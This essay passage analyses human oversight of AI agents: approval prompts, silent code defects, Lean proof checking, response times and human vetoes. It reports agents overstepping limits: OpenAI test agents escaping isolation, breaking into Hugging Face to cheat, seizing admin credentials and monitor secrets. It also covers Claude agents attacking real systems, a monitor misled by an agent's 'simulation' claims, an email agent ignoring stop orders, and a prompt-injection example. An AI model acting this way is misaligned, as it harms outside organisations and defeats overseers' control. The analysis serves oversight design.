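Anthropic gave no false-alarm rate for the classifier or the testers in this experiment, which matters because a reviewer who refuses everything catches every dangerous command. In March the classifier had blocked 0.4% of harmless actions by Anthropic's staff, so it probably didn't outperform the testers by blocking indiscriminately. For people, the only rough guide is that ordinary Claude Code users reject 3% of permission requests. If the testers refused harmless requests about as often, they were roughly four and a half times as likely to refuse a dangerous one, so some of them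 were reading the requests. After 50 prompts, though, they refused 5% of dangerous requests, barely above the ordinary users' 3% rate for all requests.

The testers also had no stake in the code, and they worked in a throwaway environment where a destructive command did no real harm. A developer might look harder at a command that could wipe their own database. But the testers knew they were being evaluated and the commands were meant to be obvious, which should have helped them. Anthropic was also studying its own product, shortly before making it the default. Willison (2026), an independent programmer, accepted that constant approval requests don't lead to safe behaviour, but pointed out that the classifier still let 11% through.

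Anthropic also examined real work sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, and had a model grade the harm in each. Among sessions where people approved actions by hand, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. These users had their own projects to protect. But they chose which mode to use, and both percentages depend on which sessions the systems flagged. If auto mode sessions were flagged more often for trivial reasons, their rate of serious harm would look lower than it was.

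Reviewing code carefully doesn't seem to stop developers from approving a coding agent's actions without a close look. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without a close look. The figure for everyone else was 67%, too close to count as a difference. Developers who had heard of security or privacy problems with agents were more likely to approve actions this way than those who had not (70% against 43%), even after the researchers adjusted for how much each developer used agents. The data are self-reported, and the sample doesn't represent all developers.

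### Plans and single commands

Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual commands. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people examine plans more closely.

People may catch more errors in plans than in individual commands, but the higher rejection rate for plans doesn't prove it. A plan contains many decisions, and a user may reject it over just one. If people object to 3% of individual decisions and a plan contains 16 of them, the chance of at least one objection is 1 − 0.97¹⁶, or about 39%. The whole difference could therefore arise even if people examined plans no more carefully than commands. Users may also reject a plan that contains no error because they have changed their minds about the feature. To find out whether people catch more errors in plans, someone would have to plant flaws in them, as Anthropic planted dangerous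 commands.

There are still good reasons to ask users to judge the plan. It is written in ordinary language, it comes before anyone has invested in the work, and users know what they wanted. Refusing a plan also does more than refusing a single command, because an agent denied one command may just look for another way to do the same thing. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They argue that permission systems should distinguish between refusing one action and ruling out a whole approach.

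Moving the decision even earlier, by having people set rules in advance, can lead them to block fewer unwanted actions. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. People who approved every action individually blocked 59.6% of these and let through 94.1% of the actions the task required. The share of overreaching actions blocked was about 20 percentage points lower in a group that first set standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information.

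The rules themselves caused little of the harm. People chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules, but when the agent asked, they approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions. Setting the rules may have made them feel protected, though Yan's experiment can't show that. Setting a general spending rule also takes a different kind of judgement from judging a plan for a particular trip.

Even a good plan can't settle everything, because some dangers appear only as the work proceeds. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Midway, hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoices into a report. The agent then asks permission to send the report to the auditor. Nothing in the request looks wrong, because the recipient is approved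 and the file name is ordinary.

The team tested four versions of the approval screen on 80 volunteers, 20 for each version. Half of the requests were unsafe.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
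| Those details, the user's instructions and a log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show what the action would cause | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more information. The further gain from arranging it better was small enough that it could be due to chance. When the danger depended on a chain of earlier steps, reviewers approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests on each of the last two screens.

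Even with the plainest screen, these volunteers refused 45% of unsafe requests, over three times the rate of Anthropic's testers. The tasks and people differed, but so did how often unsafe requests appeared. People learn to look for unsafe requests when every other request is unsafe, but not when they see only one in a whole afternoon. Unsafe requests are similarly rare in most real supervision.

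These studies favour asking people about the agent's approach at the start, and again before the few later actions that would send data out or could not be undone. The later requests should show what the agent did to reach that point. Asking about everything in between mostly uses up people's attention.

### Defects that pass the tests

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) let people examine finished work for as long as they liked, whereas a permission prompt takes seconds to answer. Thirty-six people who knew at least basic Python each used a coding agent to write six short functions, for jobs such as billing members and scheduling classes. They could read and edit the code, test it on their own examples and question the agent.

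The agent's code was correct in two of the six tasks. In two others it failed the automated tests, and a comment explained the problem. In the last two it had a silent defect, meaning it passed the tests but broke one of the written requirements. The researchers had told participants that the tests covered only basic functions and didn't guarantee that the code was right.

Participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 tasks (39%). After each task, they rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that their solution met every requirement. They gave a rating of 4 or 5 in 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed the defect (79%). Their confidence was only slightly higher when they had fixed it.

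Participants had far less trouble with visible failures, which the paper says they readily identified. However, it gives no separate detection rate for these failures, and participants couldn't finish a task until the tests passed anyway. It also doesn't give separate confidence ratings for visible failures or correct code. Those ratings would have helped show whether participants were especially sure of their wrong answers, which is more worrying than if they rated everything 4. The paper also doesn't report how often participants damaged code that was already correct.

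How well people did depended heavily on the defect. Nine of 12 noticed that the billing function ignored refunds. Only one of 12 noticed that the scheduling function treated back-to-back classes, such as one ending at ten and another starting at ten, as a single booking. The 39% average therefore reflects the researchers' choice of defects as much as people's general ability to catch them.

Dissanayake and colleagues also traced where each attempt broke down:

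| Stage reached | Tasks, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the required tests | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Two more participants fixed the defect without a targeted check. Few people skipped checking altogether. Most of those who failed reran the example they were given, asked the agent to check its own code, or tested something that wasn't broken. In 34 of the 43 misses, the person never produced any evidence of the problem. In the other nine, the evidence was on the screen, but the person misread it or failed to repair the code.

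Advanced programmers fixed 57% of silent defects and beginners 17%, though there were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. People also improved from 28% in the first half to 51% in the second, after seeing which of their earlier solutions had failed. A visible failure seemed to make people more attentive only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a visible failure, but just 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Those 11 cases involved only six people, so the difference may not be reliable.

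These were short exercises with little at stake, and some participants said they would have checked important work more carefully. The functions were also small enough to read in full. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 69% of developers agreed that line-by-line review can't keep up with the code agents write, and 51% found it hard to spot problems in code that looks plausible.

### Whether checking is easier than producing

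Many plans for supervising advanced AI assume that checking work is easier than producing it. This is clearly true of some problems. It takes a while to find two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051, but if someone suggests 83 and 97, one multiplication confirms the answer. A person could check such answers even from a machine far cleverer than they are.

The answer is easy to check because it comes with its own evidence, while the scheduling function came with nothing comparable. No single example could prove the function right. Two classes with a shared boundary could prove it wrong, but somebody had to think of that example first. Finding the right test takes creativity and much the same knowledge as writing the function.

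Once someone has pointed out an error, other people can usually confirm it quickly, and debate between AI systems is meant to exploit this. Confirming that there are no errors is much harder. In *Looks Fine to Me*, participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they fixed the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. Some of the extra time went on the repair, but participants who finished quickly had often stopped when the tests passed.

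### What a proof checker certifies

Mathematicians can confirm that a long argument contains no errors without anyone following it. Lean is a programming language in which people, and now AI models, write mathematical statements and proofs precisely enough for a computer to check. A small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from a definition, an earlier result or a basic rule of logic, and rejects the proof if any step does not. The check is the same no matter who wrote the proof or how clever or opaque it is.

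Mathematicians were using Lean to check proofs before AI could write them. Peter Scholze, a leading mathematician, wanted a formal check to convince himself that one of his own results was correct (Computational Complexity blog, 2026). Formal proof used to be very slow. *We have proof automation now* (Langley, 2026) cites seL4, the core of an operating system, whose engineers spent about ten times as long proving things about it as designing and building it. AI now does much of that labour. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) gives instructions that any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model can use to verify their own papers.

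The kernel can have faults, and AI agents are good at finding them. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that Lean's developers responded to two rounds of such discoveries in August by adding four more kernels, so anyone can recheck a proof with several programs that are unlikely to share a mistake. Claude wrote one of these kernels under close human supervision, along with a proof that the kernel's method never accepts a contradiction, provided that set theory is consistent. This kernel can recheck Lean's entire mathematical library in about 100 seconds.

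Proofs are the strongest case for supervision without understanding. Langley explains that once the statement is right, it matters that a proof exists, but its contents hardly matter. A person can therefore ignore thousands of lines they could never follow.

But they still have to check that the formal statement matches what they meant. Suppose someone asks an AI for a program that sorts a list, with a proof that the output is always in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this requirement, so the kernel will correctly accept the proof. The person forgot to require that the output contain the same items as the input. The scheduling function has the same problem, because whoever writes its formal specification would have to decide whether two classes that share a boundary overlap. If they decided wrongly, a valid proof would only confirm that the function behaves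 in the wrong way.

Definitions can mislead in the same way. *What "Lean-Verified" Means, and What It Does Not*, by the pseudonymous writer Sonny, presents seven short Lean files, most of which appear to prove that 2 + 2 = 5. Three of the files pass every automated check, including one by a separate kernel, because their definitions don't mean what a reader would expect. A reader can discover this only by reading the definitions.

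A statement is usually far shorter than its proof, so this saves a lot of work. But people may not do the remaining part well. Kaufman and Murali (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, asked 86 Python programmers to judge assertions, which are short formal claims about what a piece of code does. The programmers judged 74% of the correct assertions accurately but only 49% of the incorrect ones, and were about equally confident in both cases. Plain-English explanations did not help overall. A mathematician reading a theorem in their own field should do better, but a company can't assume that its programmers will.

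### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 problems. Nobody could have read them all carefully before publication. *OpenAI maths release* (Constantin, 2026) reported that mathematicians advising the company called the release "the beginning, not the completion".

About 45% of the 722 manuscripts OpenAI released came with Lean code. A day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three of the others because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The error broke an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. A wrong sign is the kind of error that tired readers miss and Lean's kernel catches at once. Three withdrawals out of roughly 400 manuscripts without code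 is a very low rate so far, but the true number of errors won't be known until people or machines have checked the rest.

The Lean code released with a paper doesn't always cover its main theorem. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about formal mathematics, counts 290 of OpenAI's theorems that come with Lean code. In a passage quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026), the post finds that for about 38 of them, or 13%, the code never states the paper's main theorem. One manuscript claims a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question open since 1960, but its code checks only a corollary from the same paper. OpenAI had never said that the code covered every main theorem. Still, a reader of these papers who saw "comes with Lean code" and looked no further would have wrongly assumed that the main theorem had been checked, much as participants in *Looks Fine to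 Me* trusted the passing tests.

Xena recommends several tests for AI-written Lean code before relying on it, and notes that nobody had yet run them systematically on OpenAI's release. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) is optimistic about AI's role but warns that a badly run rush to formalise everything would probably do lasting damage. For example, a subtly wrong definition would be hard to remove once thousands of later proofs depended on it.

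People can use a machine-checked proof to establish that a result is true, then work on understanding why. The Exponential Time Hypothesis was the conjecture that solving 3-SAT, a basic logic problem, takes time that grows exponentially with the problem's size. OpenAI's AI refuted it in work released on 26 October 2026, with a proof checked in Lean. As Lance Fortnow recounts in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026), researchers posted simpler proofs within days. They already knew the result was true, which made it much easier to look for a clearer argument than if they had also had to worry about a mistake in a long machine-written proof. This worked because experts could grasp the central idea. Some future proofs may be too hard to simplify, and people would then know that the result is true but understand little of why.

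### Why most agent work has no certificate

Few tasks given to agents resemble a theorem, mainly because nobody has written down exactly what would count as success. Whether an agent has succeeded at "make this page faster without breaking anything" depends on what the shop's owner would consider broken. No formal statement exists of what it means to "write a tactful reply to this customer".

Much of what matters is also outside the program. In the invented coding session, the danger was that the database was live and had no backup. A proof about the command could show exactly which columns it would delete, but not whether the accounts department still needed them. In Hossain and colleagues' example, a proof could not show that the auditor was supposed to receive only totals unless someone had written that instruction as a rule and tracked where the file's contents came from.

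Even when a program's purpose is clear, people usually prove only parts of it correct. Leangineering's *I built the RealWorld app in Lean 4* (2026) describes rebuilding an ordinary blogging website entirely in Lean, and concludes that such a site can "partly" be made correct by construction. A few properties have proofs, but the project defines a working site as one that passes two test suites. Tests are useful, but they can miss silent defects.

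As proofs become easier to produce, more work will be able to come with a certificate. It would be sensible to demand proofs first for code that encrypts messages or moves money, because people can state its requirements precisely. A person or a monitor will still judge most other work from incomplete evidence.

### An experiment on real projects

The studies so far leave out the people who matter most to the argument, experienced developers protecting a project they know well. Anthropic's testers had no stake in the code, and most of the participants in *Looks Fine to Me* were not advanced programmers. Experienced developers might do much better, or they might do worse because they are busy and the agent is nearly always right.

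A direct test would plant errors in the agent's work on the developers' own projects, much as companies send their staff fake phishing emails. The developers would agree in advance to take part over several months, without knowing when an error would appear. A safeguard would stop every planted error before it took effect. The errors would have to be rare, perhaps one in several hundred requests, because people check more carefully when they expect errors.

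Three things about the error should vary at random. It could appear in a plan, a single command or a finished piece of code, to show where it is worth asking for people's judgement. It could come early or late in a session, to separate fatigue from differences between people. And it could fall in work the developer could have done unaided or in work beyond their expertise. This last comparison matters most for override because it would measure how much worse people get at catching errors when they can't follow what the machine does.

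The researchers would also need to record how often developers reject sound work, how confident they are, and how a classifier does on the same cases. Two hundred developers with two planted errors each would give an overall catch rate accurate to within about five percentage points, though comparing the conditions would need a larger sample. Relying on experts would be much easier to defend if they caught most errors in work beyond their expertise. If they caught one in seven, as the testers did, organisations would have to stop counting their approval as a safeguard. The companies that make coding agents already have the users and software to run such a study, but someone else should choose the errors and publish the results.

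## Whether people can intervene in time

People can take as long as they like to check a proof or a finished piece of code. An agent that has gone wrong keeps working while its operator tries to understand the problem, so the operator can catch the error and still be too late. To prevent a harm altogether, people have to meet this condition:

detection time + diagnosis time + action time < time until the harm is irreversible

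The time an agent takes to do harm and the time people take to stop it are both measured from the agent's first harmful step. Suppose an agent starts deleting a company's backups and needs 20 minutes to delete them all. An alarm goes off after 8 minutes, an engineer takes 10 minutes to work out what is happening, and shutting the agent down takes another 5. The agent stops after 23 minutes, when the backups are already gone. If the engineer had shut it down first and investigated afterwards, it would have stopped after 13 minutes, and some of the backups would have survived. The company could also have given itself more time by keeping deleted backups for 30 days.

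FAA guidance assumes that pilots will respond to a runaway stabilizer within four seconds. For AI agents, several incidents in 2026 show how long people actually took to respond.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software, with a set of tasks called ExploitGym. The models ran without the usual safeguards, in an environment meant to isolate them from the internet and from each other. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents got out through an internal service that supplied them with software packages. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for a way to cheat on the tests. An unreleased research model drove most of the activity, and agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

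| Date (times in UTC) | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Left each other messages in the package service and reached the internet | An OpenAI team noticed both |
| 26–27 June | Took administrator control of the package service | Responders traced an alert to the tests and advised that there was no need to stop them |
| 4–7 July | Overloaded the package service | After another alert, OpenAI rebuilt the service and restarted the tests |
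| 8 July | Got back onto the internet | |
| 11 July | Obtained internal data from Hugging Face at 04:38 and ran their own commands there by 16:07 | |
| 13 July | Took their last recorded action against Hugging Face at 14:14 | Hugging Face cut off their network access |
| 16–17 July | Worked on breaking into OpenAI's own systems | Hugging Face announced the intrusion, and OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its data was affected |
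| 19 July | Gained administrator control of an OpenAI computing cluster | OpenAI received an alert at 12:03 and began stopping the tests at 17:37 |
| 20 July | | OpenAI connected its agents to the Hugging Face intrusion |

OpenAI noticed misbehaviour more than six weeks before the break-in and, two weeks before it, traced an alert to the tests. The alert that finally led it to stop the tests came eight days after the break-in began, and OpenAI learned a day later that its agents were responsible. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, highlights how it found out. OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials, and Hugging Face replied that it already had, because the intruder had used them.

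The June responders had an alert, enough time and a fair diagnosis. They knew that agents were passing messages through the package service and using it to reach other parts of the network, but they didn't think the tests needed stopping. The leaders who handled the July outage didn't know about the message board or why it mattered, although colleagues had seen it in May. OpenAI accepted in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that some early signals should have triggered an earlier response.

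Even on 19 July, five and a half hours passed between the alert and the first attempt to stop the tests. In that time the agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alarm. (The AI Security Institute ended its runs within an hour of noticing a problem later that month, but its agents had already been active for three days.) Besides ending the tests, OpenAI's responders had to remove 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created and disable 311 storage areas they had used for messages. The company reported by 23 July that it had shut down everything running on that family of models, but on 29 July it found another version still running.

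### How Hugging Face caught the intruders

Hugging Face's technical timeline, quoted at length in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, including the agents' preparations on other companies' systems before the break-in. Most of the actions failed (Fortune, 2026), but frequent failures do little to slow an agent when each attempt takes seconds. On Saturday 11 July alone, the agents took 7,677 actions, or one every 11 seconds on average, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*.

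Hugging Face uses a language model to sort its security alerts, and its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits this system with connecting the signals that revealed the attack. The company then used AI agents to analyse the intruder's log in hours instead of the usual days. But several of its security tools had picked up signs of the attack earlier, and nobody had raised the priority of those signs. About 58 hours passed between the first leak and the last recorded action, and by then the attacking agents had copied four private code repositories and read five datasets related to security tests. Much of this happened over a weekend, and Hugging Face has since arranged for serious alerts to page someone within minutes on any day of the week.

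The defenders also had some luck. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), a study by staff of METR and Redwood Research, found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. By the morning of 12 July many of their runs had ended, including those of all the main coordinators the researchers could identify. The agents took half as many actions on 12 July as on 11 July, even though Hugging Face had not yet cut them off. If the runs had lasted longer, the defenders would have faced much more activity on the Monday.

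OpenAI has since changed how its staff respond to alarms. It aims to notify them within 30 minutes of a monitor flagging something. If they can't establish within another 30 minutes that a severe alert is false, they should pause the activity. This makes pausing the default, whereas in June the responders needed a reason to stop the tests. That is probably the most useful change, because it lets people act before they finish diagnosing the problem. OpenAI is also working on ending tests automatically when nobody responds, and eventually wants fully automatic shutdown for severe problems.

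OpenAI calculates that its current monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the break-in. This estimate may be too favourable, because the company refined its monitoring during the investigation, knowing what the agents had done. Two weeks' warning also didn't help the staff on duty in June.

Agents already make some decisions among themselves too quickly for a 30-minute rule. One agent hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems because it thought this was outside its task. Another agent then posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent continued.

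### Anthropic's search through old test runs

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to look for similar cases. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), on 23 July the company stopped all its cybersecurity tests and began reviewing 141,006 test runs in which Claude might have reached the internet. By the next day it had found three incidents in which Claude had broken into real organisations' systems, the earliest in April. Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic reached had noticed anything.

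In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, in records that the first search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. Detection took about three months for the April incident and about seven for the January one.

The runs lasted between about 10 and 34 hours, so a person watching live would have had plenty of time to end them. But there are too many runs for people to watch. At ten minutes a run, reading 141,006 of them would take one person about 23,500 hours, or nearly 12 years of full-time work. So software has to monitor the agents while they are still running.

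Anthropic tested whether its monitors would have caught the first three incidents. Its new live monitors, which block actions, reliably caught them. A monitor that reads records afterwards would probably have missed the most worrying case, in which an agent running on Mythos 5 published a harmful software package. The agent had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor treated this claim as true. The monitor flagged about 1% of the actions when it was shown the agent's reasoning and about 50% when it was not. This supports Anthropic's decision to hide an agent's explanations from the classifier in auto mode.

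The same case shows how little time even an automatic safeguard may have. The agent had put the package in a public library that programmers around the world use. The library's security system removed it automatically after about an hour, but 15 systems had already installed and run it. One belonged to a security company, and the agent used credentials from that system to get further into the company's systems.

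One of the other agents, running on an internal research model, stopped on its own when it realised that its target was real. That is what Anthropic wants, but when researchers replayed parts of the run, the model usually continued the attack.

### Summer Yue's inbox

In February 2026, Summer Yue, the alignment director at Meta, asked an AI agent to look through an inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, but to do nothing until she told it to. It started deleting her emails anyway. Willison reproduced her account and described her screenshot of the conversation. At 6:00 pm she asked the agent what it was doing. She told it not to do that at 6:01, to stop at 6:02, and to stop again, in capitals, at 6:03. The agent kept issuing commands. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer it was on to end it.

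Yue says the agent had lost her instruction. A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so when a session grows too long, the software replaces the older part with a summary, a process called compaction. According to Yue, the agent had behaved well on a small test inbox, but her real one was large enough to trigger compaction, and the summary left out the instruction to wait. The website CoClaw notes that OpenClaw's documents don't independently confirm this cause, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) also treats it as her account.

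Compaction would explain why the agent started deleting without permission, but not why it kept deleting after Yue sent three messages telling it to stop. It isn't clear from Yue's account whether the software held her messages back until the agent finished a batch of commands, or the agent received them and carried on.

Either way, Yue's messages were requests. A request works only if the software delivers it and the model reads it before its next action, accepts that the sender is entitled to give it, and puts it ahead of the task. An enforced stop needs none of this, because it ends the program or cuts off its access. In Munirathinam's tests, agents asked to stop often carried on, while a program outside the model ended every run. A button on Yue's phone that withdrew the agent's access to her mail account would have worked no matter what the agent remembered.

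The same distinction applies to approval. The instruction "Don't do anything until I tell you to" was part of the conversation, so the agent could lose it. A mail system that required the owner's confirmation before deleting anything would still have enforced the rule after compaction.

Enforced stops have weaknesses too. Some services keep accepting a login until it expires, even after the owner has cancelled it. On 19 July, some of OpenAI's agents found a key that earlier agents had left behind and used it to issue themselves new administrator credentials. Cancelling credentials one at a time won't stop agents that can issue themselves new ones.

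### How trading halts buy time

Stock markets have had this problem for longer, because trading programs can lose more money in a minute than a person can account for in a day. Exchanges respond with automatic halts. These are enforced stops, because the exchange stops matching orders and traders don't have to cooperate.

On 6 May 2010 US share prices plunged and recovered within about half an hour, in what became known as the flash crash. In a joint report that September, staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission traced it to a nervous market and one very large order. At 2:32 pm a trader started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, that tracked the S&P 500 share index. The program sold at a rate of 9% of the recent trading volume, regardless of price or time. Other programs traded the same contracts back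 and forth, which raised the volume and made the first program sell faster. In the four and a half minutes before 2:45:28, the price of the contracts fell by more than 5%.

At that moment the futures exchange's software paused trading for five seconds. Selling pressure eased, buyers returned, and the price began to recover soon after trading resumed. Five seconds is too short for a person to diagnose anything, so the pause must have helped mainly by interrupting the programs' reactions to each other. It's hard to prove that the price wouldn't have recovered anyway. But many individual shares had no comparable pause, and they kept falling. Over 20,000 trades in more than 300 securities were at prices at least 60% away from their values moments before. The exchanges and the industry regulator later cancelled them, which was possible only because a trade is easier to reverse than most harms.

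US regulators have approved trading halts that give people time to intervene. If the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close, trading in all shares stops for 15 minutes, unless it is late in the day. It stops again at 13%, and at 20% the market closes until the next day. Each share also has a band around its average price over the last five minutes. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes. None of these halts requires anyone to understand why a price is falling.

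Two years after the flash crash, a program at the trading firm Knight Capital malfunctioned, and the firm depended on people to stop it. According to the SEC's 2013 order against the firm, Knight had installed new software on seven of eight servers, and the update reactivated old code on the eighth. When the market opened on 1 August 2012, that server started sending orders without tracking how many it had already filled. It had 212 customer orders to fill, and in 45 minutes it made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight lost over $460 million, or about $10 million a minute.

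Before the market opened, one of Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but the firm hadn't designed these messages as alerts and people didn't generally read them. Once trading began, staff could see that something was wrong but not what. They guessed that the new software was at fault and removed it from the seven servers where it worked, which set off the old code on those as well. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't connected the limit to anything that could stop the orders. If it had, the program might have stopped within seconds, before anyone had diagnosed the fault.

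Trading halts carry over to agents only in part. All the orders for a market pass through a few exchanges, and a falling price is easy to measure, whereas agents can act through many services and no measure like a price shows how much harm they are doing. A company can create something similar by sending all its agents' outside actions through one gateway that pauses them when they pass a measurable limit. Like a spending cap, the limit has to cover all the agents together. If the 7,677 actions of 11 July had been spread evenly over about 700 agents, each would have taken only about 11 that day and probably never reached a per-agent limit.

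### What a stop mechanism needs

These incidents suggest some requirements for stopping agents:

- An enforced stop uses credentials the agent can't read or replace.
- People can trigger it from wherever they receive the alarm, including a phone.
- It reaches every copy of the agent, along with the accounts and stored messages that would let another agent continue the work.
- Someone on duty at all hours may use it without asking permission, and faces no blame for a false alarm.
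- The agent can also stop itself. In Anthropic's fourth incident, the agent broke into outside systems after trying and failing to abandon its task.

Stopping can also do harm, as in the earlier example of an agent halted halfway through moving customer records. A program that controls an insulin pump or balances a power grid can't simply be switched off. Halting one part of a system can also cause problems in others. On 24 August 2015, trading paused 1,278 times in 471 shares and funds, according to SEC staff, and traders struggled to price funds whose underlying shares had stopped trading.

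Hugging Face had a similar problem while investigating the attack, when safeguards meant to prevent attacks hindered its response. The commercial AI models it tried first refused to analyse the intruder's commands because their safety filters couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker, so the company had to switch to a model it could run on its own computers.

Designers have to decide in advance what each system should do when someone stops it. For many agents, the best first step is to block new actions that affect the outside world while leaving the machine and its records intact. This takes seconds and is easy to reverse, so people can do it on weak evidence. Ending the program and undoing its work can wait until they know more. If stopping is dangerous, the system needs a simple backup like those used in runtime assurance, such as a fixed insulin dose, and staff need to have practised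 switching to it.

### Measuring the margin

Companies could find out whether people are keeping up with agents by timing both the agents' actions and the human response. For each real or simulated incident, they would record four moments: the first harmful action, the first alert, the decision to stop, and the agent's last action. They should report the time between the alert and the decision separately, because OpenAI lost two weeks at that stage in June and July, and a single average would hide such a delay.

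Averages also hide the slow responses, which matter most. A team that usually reacts in ten minutes but takes six hours on Sundays leaves its company unprotected on Sundays. Unannounced drills at random hours would show how often the team misses its deadline. The company would need about 59 consecutive successful drills to show with 95% confidence that the team misses fewer than one in 20.

The time an agent takes to do something nobody can undo changes with every new model. Testers could measure it by giving the agent a copy of the company's systems and timing it. The time also depends on the harm. OpenAI's agents went from running their first commands at Hugging Face to controlling several of its computing clusters in under 13 hours, but the first leak of internal data took about three minutes. No human response would have prevented that leak, and Hugging Face could only replace the stolen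 credentials afterwards.

OpenAI's new procedure allows up to an hour between a monitor's warning and a pause, which is well within the 13 hours an intrusion took. But if better models halve the length of an intrusion four times, to about 49 minutes, people could follow the procedure perfectly and still be too late.

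## Whether a human veto helps when the machine is the better judge

A person who notices a machine's decision and stops it in time can still make things worse, because the machine may have been right. The value of a veto depends on how many bad and good decisions it stops, and on how harmful an error is compared with blocking a correct decision. The hypothetical reviewer of 1,000 decisions caught 12 of the machine's 20 errors and wrongly objected to 98 correct decisions. That veto does more good than harm only if an error is more than about eight times as harmful as blocking a correct decision.

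The calculation applies to a competent machine that has the same goals as its users and sometimes errs at random. Nearly all the experiments are about such random errors. If a competent machine has the wrong goal, its bad decisions are the ones that serve that goal, and they could easily do more than eight times as much harm as a mistaken veto. But the machine may also choose the bad decisions its reviewer is least likely to notice. If the reviewer catches one of the 20 errors instead of 12, an error has to do 98 times as much harm as a mistaken veto before the veto is worth having. A veto may therefore help little against random errors but a great deal against a wrong goal, provided people still catch some of the bad decisions.

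### People and AI on the same task

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people and the AI did separately and together. In more than 95% of the combined systems, a person saw the AI's output and then made the final decision, which amounts to a veto.

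The results are in Hedges' *g*, the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores. If the typical spread on a test is 10 points, a *g* of −0.23 means a loss of 2.3 points.

| People and AI together, compared with | *g* |
|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 |
| The better of the two | −0.23 |
| The better of the two, where people were better alone | +0.46 |
| The better of the two, where the AI was better alone | −0.54 |

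Adding an AI usually helped people, but adding a person to an AI that was already better usually made results worse. One of the experiments shows both effects, using the same set-up for two tasks and an AI that was 73% accurate on each. People spotting fake hotel reviews were 55% accurate alone and 69% with the AI, four percentage points below the AI alone. People identifying birds were 81% accurate alone and 90% with the AI, better than either alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to distrust the machine, which fits these results, though they did not test it.

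They also found that showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation had no detectable effect on how well the human and AI performed together, which weakens the case that a better display would make the veto useful.

Most of those systems predate today's language models. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and read newer studies, and collected 1,955 results on generative AI from 420 papers. People and AI together again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.35). The second figure rests on only 171 results, because few studies tested the AI alone. The agents may also have misread some papers, and people checked only 30 papers at each stage. Still, these results agree with the earlier ones, and the two sets of studies barely overlap.

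In the newer set, people and AI did better when they divided the work than when both did all of it. This is only a correlation, but it makes sense, because a person given a part of the job they do well can contribute without having to guess when the machine is wrong.

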